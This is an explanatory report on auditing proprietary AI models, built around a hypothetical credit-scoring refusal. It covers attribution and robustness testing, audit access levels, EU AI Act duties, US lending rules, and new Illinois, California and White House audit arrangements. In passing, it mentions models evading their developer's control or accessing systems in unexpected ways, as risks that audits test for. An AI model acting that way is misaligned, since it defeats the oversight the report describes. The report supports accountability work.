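# Auditing deployed AI models with attribution and robustness measurements

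## What do attribution, robustness and audit mean?

An AI audit is a structured judgement of whether the evidence about an AI system meets stated criteria. Regulators and outside auditors are increasingly asked to make this judgement about proprietary models, whose owners keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the data or the code confidential. Researchers have proposed two kinds of measurement as evidence. Attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. Robustness testing measures how far inputs or conditions can change before the model stops behaving as required.

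A hypothetical bank uses a proprietary model to decide on home loans. The bank is the model's deployer, and the software company that built the model and sells it to lenders is the developer. An applicant enters her income, debts, years in her present job and postcode, and a credit bureau adds her record of late payments. The model gives her a score below the bank's cut-off, and the bank refuses the loan. When she asks why, the loan officer can see very little besides the score, because the developer treats the model as a trade secret. She complains to the regulator, which is concerned that the model may have used her postcode as a proxy for her race, and that the refusal may have depended on a trivial detail, such as a salary figure that was rounded down.

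### Audits, tests, benchmarks and certificates

People use the word "audit" loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US civil-liberties organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, found that writers often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to provoke bad outputs) interchangeably. Others distinguish between them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology, and "assurance" when assessors also examine how the company works.

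Standards bodies use a stricter vocabulary, written for audits in general rather than for AI. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the audit criteria are met. Those criteria can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or a company's own policy. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for product testing and certification, notes that the requirements must exist before the audit starts, since otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect. Bogen similarly argues that people who evaluate AI should fix the range of acceptable results before they run the test.

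For the credit model, one criterion might be that the postcode must not act as a substitute for race. The evidence could include test results, records of how the developer trained the model, and interviews with the developer's staff. The auditor then uses this evidence to determine whether the model conforms to the criterion. Without a criterion, a regulator that learned the postcode accounted for a fifth of the applicant's shortfall would have no way of deciding whether that share was too high.

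A test is narrower than an audit. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. For example, the auditor could submit the applicant's file a thousand times, each time with a slightly different income, and count the refusals. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that tests yield observations about behaviour under particular conditions, while an audit must judge whether all the evidence is adequate for its purpose and state the limits of that judgement.

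A benchmark is a test given in the same form to many models so that people can compare their scores. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats a benchmark as one possible design for the evaluation within an audit. The credit model could get the highest score on a benchmark for predicting defaults on old loans and still violate discrimination law, because the benchmark doesn't measure discrimination.

Certification, the last step in the process, is in ISO/IEC's terms a third party's formal statement that the requirements have been shown to be met. When a company makes such a statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. A certification covers a stated scope and carries no legal guarantee of its own, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. Computer scientists use "robustness certificate" to mean an exact or statistical proof that an output stays the same for every input change within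 a stated limit. The developer could hold such a proof for a model that nobody has audited.

A third-party auditor here means any auditor outside the company whose system is being audited, regardless of who pays for the work. ISO/IEC uses a stricter definition, under which an audit by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the company's behalf and under its control. The standards also differ on regulators. ISO counts regulatory authorities as third parties, whereas ISO/IEC counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties, meaning those with a user's interest in the product.

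Research on AI audits often falls short of these definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered lacked an external, independent auditor and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. But more than 66% were concepts or proposals, so the figures are better evidence about a young research field than about working auditors.

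### Two senses of transparency

If the regulator asks for "transparency" about the refusal, it could mean disclosure or traceability. Disclosure is what the company reveals, such as the bank telling applicants that a model scores them, or the developer publishing a sheet on the model's accuracy. Traceability is whether anyone can follow a particular decision back to its causes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* similarly distinguishes a process that is open to inspection from the ability to know how and why a model performed as it did in a specific context.

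A system can be transparent in one sense but not the other. The developer might publish eighty pages of documentation that don't let anyone work out why the bank refused this applicant, or its engineers might be able to trace her refusal easily but tell no one. Legal texts tend to combine the two senses. *Transparency Obligations*, a guide to the European Union's AI Act, quotes the Act's Recital 27, whose single definition of transparency covers traceability and explainability as well as informing deployers and affected people.

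Disclosure is limited as evidence because the company chooses what to disclose. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc et al., 2023) objected that under the proposed AI Act, the software provider would shape what outsiders see, and nobody external would check whether its account was accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) adds that many details that matter for safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that the public could not interpret them without experts. It proposes that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish conclusions others can rely on.

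Traceability depends on record-keeping as much as on mathematics. Under guidelines from PANELFIT, a European research project, organisations should document how they gathered and labelled their data, which algorithms they used and what decisions the system made, so that someone can later identify why a decision went wrong. The bank would therefore need to keep the applicant's file exactly as the model received it. If the bank has overwritten her salary figure with a corrected one, the regulator can no longer reproduce the score.

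### Attribution

An attribution gives each feature, or item of the input such as income, a number for how much it contributed to a particular output. For the refused applicant, it might show that her late payments lowered the model's score a lot, her postcode lowered it a little, and her income raised it. The regulator could use these numbers to learn whether her postcode was a major factor in the refusal.

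Many of these methods work by altering a feature and observing the effect on the model. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, describe the usual way to measure a feature's direct influence on a proprietary model. The auditor replaces the feature with random noise throughout a dataset and measures how much less accurate the model becomes, without needing to know how the model works. But this produces one figure for the whole set of applicants, and the regulator also has to explain a single refusal. The formulas for dividing up an individual score come later in this report, with the audit procedure that uses them.

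The influence of race is harder to measure because the bank's form does not ask for it, so a direct measurement would show no influence. Adler and colleagues point to redlining, the historical practice in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used the zip code, which is strongly linked to race in a segregated city. Race then influences the outcome indirectly, through a proxy. Scrambling race and zip code together does not isolate this influence, because the zip code may also carry information unrelated to race, and other features may be proxies too.

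Their own method alters the data just enough that nobody could predict an applicant's race from the remaining features, then runs the same model on the altered data. They attribute any fall in accuracy to the influence of race, whether direct or through proxies. The bank's regulator can only alter the data this way if it knows the applicants' race, which the bank may never have recorded.

Even a perfect attribution shows only what moved the model's score. It doesn't show whether a feature is relevant to repayment or whether the bank was allowed to use it. The auditor needs the audit criterion to decide whether the use was allowed. Most attributions are also estimates, so the auditor has to ask about their faithfulness, meaning how closely they match what the model computes.

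### Robustness

Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as required when inputs or conditions change. A robustness measurement could show the regulator whether the applicant would have received the same answer if her recorded income had been slightly different.

Calling a model robust makes little sense without saying what it is robust to. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for a claim that specifies the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions under which it should do so and the criterion for passing. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when a stated amount of random noise affects the pictures. Passing that test is no evidence of how the classifier handles fog or blur. The bank's developer might likewise claim that errors of up to 2% in recorded income change fewer than one decision in a thousand. Even if true, that would not show how the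 model would perform in a recession.

Some changes are deliberate. A mortgage broker might discover that the model favours applicants who hold several unused credit cards, and coach clients to open them. Researchers call resistance to such manipulation adversarial robustness, and distinguish it from resistance to changes that arise naturally, such as data-entry errors or a shift in who applies for loans. Testers can try many changes of either type and report the failures they find. A robustness certificate covers every change within its limit, including those no tester tried.

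A good robustness result cannot show by itself that the original refusal was right. A model that refused every applicant would pass any test of whether small changes alter its decisions. Sometimes the decision should change. If the applicant's income doubled, a model that returned the same score would be failing to account for relevant information. The robustness claim therefore has to include the required behaviour.

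### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can measure depends on what the developer and the bank let them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that much of the later literature uses.

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but nothing else. The auditor can submit invented applicants who differ only in postcode, for instance, and compare their scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an audit, because the outputs come from the system being audited and show how it would behave in practice.

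With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal computations. The auditor can then calculate which changes to the applicant's file would move the score most, rather than guess which might reverse the decision.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: documents, data, code and internal test results. With this access, the auditor might discover that the developer trained the model on loans from a period when human officers routinely turned down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The weights alone would not reveal that history. Outside-the-box access does not replace the other kinds, because an auditor who has every document may still be unable to run the model.

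Writers define types of access differently, so it helps to check how an audit report uses its labels. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code and the training procedure, but usually not the training data. Casper and colleagues class all three as outside-the-box access, as this report does. They also describe grey-box access, in which the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. Auditors and companies disagree about how much access an audit needs.

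### Why a deployed model differs from a laboratory one

In a laboratory, researchers usually test one fixed model on one fixed set of data. The bank's model is part of a larger system. An online form collects the applicant's details, an outside service confirms her salary, the credit bureau supplies her payment history, and a rule that the bank wrote turns the score into a yes or a no. If the bureau's feed had failed that morning and sent a blank, the bank might have refused her even though the model worked as its developer intended. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system by examining one component. Practitioners recognise the problem. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 of them about 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits, and the comments led the researchers to add a requirement on external components and supply chains.

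A deployed model also meets data unlike the data its developer used. If the developer trained it on borrowers from years of low interest rates, its scores may mislead once rates rise, even though nobody has touched the model. Evidence from before the change then describes conditions that no longer hold.

The system may also change, because the developer retrains the model every few months or the bank moves its cut-off. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions fail. Other industries address this problem by systematically repeating assessments to keep a statement of conformity valid, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance. Bogen also calls on auditors to disclose which version of a system they examined. That detail could decide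 the applicant's case. If the bank refused her in March and the developer replaced the model in May, an auditor who arrives in June will be testing a model that never scored her, unless somebody kept the old one.

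## What does the law ask a deployed model to show?

The regulator examining the bank's home-loan model would look first to the law for audit criteria. The broadest law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, many of which are covered by Annex III, which lists uses such as scoring people's credit risk. Most of these duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider, and some fall on the bank.

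### Information for the bank

Article 13 governs what the developer must tell the bank. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an official online copy of the text as of July 2026, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions stating the system's purpose, the accuracy and robustness it showed in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. The bank might learn from these instructions that the developer never tested the model on self-employed applicants.

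The instructions must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A developer whose product calculates attributions would have to describe that function. It's much less clear whether the law requires other developers to add one.

Damen, Wiersma and colleagues go further in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, arguing that the Act implicitly requires explainability techniques because people affected by a decision can complain and ask for an explanation. Engineering guidance in the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* likewise matches such techniques to particular paragraphs of Article 13. This reading is plausible because a loan officer who sees only a score can hardly interpret it. But a simple scorecard, whose points the officer can add up by hand, would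 meet the same requirement without attribution software.

Damen and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, also show what attribution evidence might look like. They trained a model on a public loan dataset and used LIME, a common attribution method, to explain why the model rated one application 82% likely to be a bad loan. The main factors were the applicant's low checking account balance and young age. This explanation could help a loan officer interpret the score and help an auditor spot that the model penalises youth.

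### Accuracy and robustness

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. That level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to *Recital 74*, one of the Act's introductory clauses, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

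The developer must declare how accurate the system is and which metrics it used, but chooses those metrics itself. If 95 of every 100 borrowers repay their loans, a model that approves everybody is right 95% of the time. Its developer could truthfully declare 95% accuracy even though the model identifies no defaulters.

Article 15 covers accidental and deliberate disturbances in separate paragraphs. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would include a salary figure that somebody rounded down. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities, for example with inputs designed to make the model err. A robustness certificate could be evidence of either kind of resilience if its limit on input changes matched the errors or attacks that the bank should expect.

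Neither paragraph specifies how large a disturbance the model must withstand. An auditor could confirm the developer's claim that income errors of up to 2% change fewer than one decision in a thousand, and still not be able to tell from Article 15 whether that was good enough. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that the Act and the voluntary US risk-management framework for AI set expectations but don't specify how to carry out a robustness audit. The Act leaves the technical work for later, telling the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, aims to inform that work and examines how recent machine-learning research complicates it.

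In the meantime, the evidence could be weak. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contains a compliance checklist with a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports have been "completed and recorded". A developer could answer yes even if the recorded results were terrible. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers a more demanding approach, in which controls become stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe or more uncertain. An auditor could use it to argue that a home-loan model needs tighter limits than a film recommender, but not to determine how much tighter.

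### An explanation for the applicant

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the refused applicant has a right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank, rather than the developer, of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

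An attribution could help the bank identify those main elements, but attribution methods can disagree, and the article doesn't say which to use. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with SHAP, a common method, on a model that predicted diabetes. For a 30-year-old patient, the paper's method counted age as lowering the predicted risk, while SHAP counted it as raising the risk. They can differ because the paper's method estimates how much knowing a feature should change one's prediction of the model's output, while SHAP estimates how much the output moves when the feature changes. If a bank's methods disagreed in this way, it could give an applicant either explanation of how her age affected the decision and describe it as clear and meaningful.

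*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 should let people recognise when their rights have been violated, and should therefore disclose the specific data used. This is BEUC's position in a debate, and the article's wording is much less detailed.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, read this phrase to include the reasons for a particular result. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the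 Court interpreted the phrase to mean that the company must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the decision.

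### Who assesses the model before sale

The Act calls its pre-sale check a conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the developer of a credit-scoring system carries out this check itself, without a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a national authority). According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, the developer checks that it has a quality management system and technical documentation, and that the system's design and monitoring plan match that documentation.

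Developers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose self-assessment only if they have applied the relevant EU standards in full. For products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, developers follow the assessment procedure in those laws, which often involves a notified body.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring by amending Article 43, but there are few signs of preparation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems have a code. An employee of the developer would therefore probably be the first person to judge any attribution or robustness evidence for the bank's model.

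A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial, so a developer that retrains its model every few months has a reason to describe the retraining in its original paperwork.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's high-risk chapter, which contain Articles 13 and 15, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among these uses. AI in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

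The postponement does not cover Article 43, which is in a later section of the same chapter. But the requirements that a developer must assess its system against are postponed, so for now the article has little to apply to.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It belongs to another chapter, so under the Act's timetable it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part. A transitional rule, Article 111(2), adds to the doubt by exempting operators, including deployers, from the Act if their high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules take effect, unless its design changes significantly after that date. The bank could argue from this wording that it owes the applicant no Article 86 explanation for a model it installed in 2025. Her lawyer could reply, also with support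 from the wording, that legislators postponed three named sections and chose to leave Article 86 alone.

| Provision | Who must act | When it applies to credit scoring | Metric or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Developer | From 2 December 2027 | No explanation metric; developer reports the robustness it tested |
| Article 15 | Developer | From 2 December 2027 | No pass mark; developer chooses and declares accuracy metrics |
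| Article 43 | Developer, assessing itself | Since 2 August 2026, with little effect yet | None |
| Article 86 | Bank | Since 2 August 2026, though the bank could dispute this | None |

The same transitional rule could keep an old credit model outside Articles 13 and 15 indefinitely. The Omnibus lets a developer keep selling copies of a model first sold before the deadline, as long as the design stays the same. Neither the rule nor its explanatory recital mentions retraining, so developers and regulators may well disagree about whether a model with new weights has a new design.

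To measure the influence of race, Adler and colleagues' method needs data on the applicants' race, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows developers and deployers to process such data where that is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. But the article doesn't require the bank to look for bias. It also forbids passing the data to other parties or giving them access, so an outside auditor may have to ask the bank to run the test and report the result.

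### Standards that could supply the numbers

Any robustness thresholds in EU law will probably come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the presumption begins only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

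The standards are late. In October 2025 the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC (2025), announced exceptional measures to have them available by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced it had published the reference to the first one, EN 18286:2026, on quality management, in the Official Journal. That standard can help a developer to organise its work, but an auditor would not find in it a limit on how many decisions a rounding error may change.

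Outsiders also have trouble following how these standards are drafted. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to ensure more transparency in the process. If a committee sets a limit for robustness, applicants and auditors will have good reason to want to know how it arrived at the figure.

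Until then, an auditor has to propose a threshold and defend it. For the credit model, the auditor might examine the bank's records, find that most mistakes in recorded income are smaller than 2%, and test whether errors of that size change more than one decision in a thousand. Although the records would support the 2% figure, the limit of one in a thousand would still be a judgement, and another auditor might choose one in ten thousand. The auditor should therefore agree the threshold with the regulator before testing, and report the measurement separately from the conclusion about whether the model complies.

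### Medicines regulators name methods

European medicines regulators have been more specific about attribution. The European Medicines Agency's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines accepts models that are hard to interpret in some circumstances, and encourages companies to support them with explainability techniques such as SHAP and LIME. In July 2025, the European Commission put out for consultation a stricter draft annex to the EU's rules on drug manufacturing. Manufacturers that test a model for a critical task would have to record which features contributed to a decision, such as rejecting a product, and someone would have to review whether those features were appropriate. The draft suggested using SHAP, LIME or heat maps for this.

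Under the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications, a company would define the question the model helps to answer, assess the risk of a wrong answer, and then plan what evidence would make the model credible for that use. The draft discusses performance measures but prescribes no explainability metric. The European approach makes it easier to compare two companies' evidence, because both are likely to submit the same kind of chart. Neither approach sets a passing score, and a SHAP chart can look persuasive even when it misrepresents the model.

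### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law has required lenders to explain refusals since long before modern AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must either give its reasons or tell her she can request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It isn't enough to tell her she failed to reach the qualifying score.

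The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to describing an attribution method. It doesn't require lenders to use any one method to select the reasons for a denial based on a scoring system, but it gives two examples. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off. In the other, the lender compares them with the average among all applicants. In both, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

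The choice between them can change the main reason, even when both calculations are correct. Suppose the applicant gets 20 points for her payment record and 30 for her income. People just above the cut-off average 40 and 35, so she falls short by 20 points on payment record and 5 on income, and the main reason is her payment record. All applicants together average 42 and 55, so against them she falls short by 22 points on payment record and 25 on income, and the main reason is her income. A complex model may not give separate points for each factor, in which case the bank would need an attribution method to divide up the score before making either comparison.

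The commentary also requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason just because the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness. If her postcode was a principal reason, the notice must include it. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

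The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It took the view that a lender can't use its model's complexity to excuse a vague notice, and can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason is inaccurate. Circulars are easier to withdraw than regulations, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. An auditor should therefore check a circular's current status before citing it, and take the audit criterion from Regulation B, which binds lenders even if the guidance is withdrawn.

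### What the bank owes the applicant

If the bank were in the EU and refused her today, its strongest duty would come from the GDPR, because its own rule automatically turned the score into a refusal. If she asked, it would have to explain how it used her data, perhaps by telling her that two fewer late payments would have changed the result. She could also cite Article 86 of the AI Act, but the bank could dispute that it applies. The developer would have no duty under Articles 13 and 15 of that Act before December 2027, and might have none after that if it didn't change the model's design.

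An American bank would have to act sooner than the European one, sending the applicant its principal reasons, or an offer to provide them, within the notice period. A faithful attribution would help it choose the right reasons. Because some of the information that counted against her came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would also require the bank to identify the bureau and tell her that she can dispute errors in its file. Neither bank would have to tell her whether an unrounded salary figure would have got her the loan, though the European bank could choose to explain its decision that way.

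## Who measures, who audits and who enforces?

An explanation or robustness figure from the developer does little to help the refused applicant unless someone outside the company checks it and someone with legal power acts on the result. Most proposals divide the work in roughly the same way. The developer tests its model and keeps records. The bank, as deployer, adds data that only it has, such as how often it refuses real applicants from each neighbourhood. An auditor examines this evidence, ideally repeats some of the measurements, and reports whether the model meets the criteria. A regulator decides who may act as an auditor and penalises violations.

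Proposals differ over who the auditor should be. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal reviews. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, describes a wide range of proposals. Some rely on private firms that audit particular uses or certify models against specific claims. Others would create a single testing body, have a government agency approve systems before release, or place outside evaluators within AI companies.

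Lawmakers have enacted only parts of this. Their laws also differ in whether the auditor examines the model's behaviour, such as how a credit score changes with the postcode, or only the company's procedures, such as whether it assigned anyone to look for such changes. Attribution and robustness measurements provide evidence about behaviour, but an auditor can review procedures without running the model.

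### Illinois requires audits of the largest developers

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of companies that build the most powerful AI models. The state Senate passed the law, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

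The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers very few companies. Its audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue, including its affiliates', above $500 million in the previous year. A credit-scoring model needs far less computing power, so the bank's developer would almost certainly be exempt.

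The Act addresses "catastrophic risk" rather than harms such as discrimination in lending. The term means a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that first becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to comply with the audit duty. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with its duties under this part of the Act, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

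This audit checks whether the developer followed its own procedures. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model on a set of hacking tasks and to add safeguards if the model solves more than half of them. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test, recorded the score and added the safeguards if the score required them. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or judge whether one half was a sensible threshold. A developer with an undemanding framework therefore faces an easier audit. But it can't invent good results, because the Act separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

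The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full evidence. The Act is slightly ambiguous here, because another provision exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

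Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it's a much smaller share. Violations include failing to hire an auditor and failing to follow the company's own framework. A bad audit report could give the Attorney General evidence of a violation, but it isn't a violation in itself.

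### California regulates the auditors

California has set rules for AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that he also called on the federal government to pass national regulations.

One of the laws, SB 813, creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state designates for their expertise. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designation, according to the bill text on the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so no developer or deployer has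 to hire an IVO.

A company such as the bank's developer might still buy an audit, partly as protection against future lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

Each IVO applicant, rather than the state, proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it will use, and the agency considers them as part of the application. One IVO might propose to calculate attributions for a sample of refused loans, and another to change every loan applicant's income by 2% and count the reversed decisions. This flexibility is useful while nobody agrees on the best methods. But two IVOs' conclusions about the same model may be impossible to compare, and a developer could choose the IVO whose metrics make its product look best. The law requires the agency to convene working groups on standards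 that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. These groups could narrow the differences between IVOs' methods.

An earlier version of the bill gave the state a larger role. It would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The minimum standards would have focused on whether the system itself met California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards on whether it substantially exceeded them. The enacted law has no such commission. It allows IVOs to examine a model's behaviour and has the agency consider their ability to assess a model in operation, but it does not guarantee that any particular model will be examined.

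The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor who tested only whether the credit score changes with the postcode could argue that the law doesn't apply. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the law more broadly, as a ban on unregistered AI audits in general.

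AB 1405 is more demanding about the audit report. The auditor must describe anything within the scope that it didn't assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. If the bank's developer refused to let the auditor run the model, the report would have to disclose that. But the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone other than the audited company, so the applicant might never read it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. It can also remove the auditor from the register, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem.

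Virginia is only studying whether to license IVOs. As introduced, HB 797 would have let a state agency license them, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead directs a legislative commission to evaluate the idea and report by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider whether measurable metrics for AI risk are available. The study does not require audits of behaviour or procedures. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

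Illinois won't require its first AI audits until 2028, and California won't require auditors to register until 2029, so any AI audits under these laws in 2027 will be voluntary. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit", which may be true of new legislation.

### Promises to the White House and bills in Congress

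Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the Trump administration in September and agreed deadlines for it in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

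The accord deals more with model behaviour than the Illinois law does. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the auditors will "monitor model safety". The companies' controls are meant to stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could test this by giving a model a task and recording which systems it tries to enter.

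But the promises are voluntary, and the companies set their own internal standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The published deadlines also don't specify how deep the audits should go, which Brundage and colleagues' proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels could help to define. An independent committee of each company's own board would conduct the first review of compliance, and the companies "will aim" to convene these committees by the end of January.

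The federal government has its own evaluators at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. They don't depend on AI companies for fees, but they do face political pressure. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News, found that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that both negotiates an accord with the companies and directs the public evaluators may have an interest in hearing that the accord is working.

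Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, so they would cover models' behaviour as well as paperwork.

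Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

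None of the bills would override stronger state laws. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the Act, as long as that law is at least substantially equivalent and requires independent audits.

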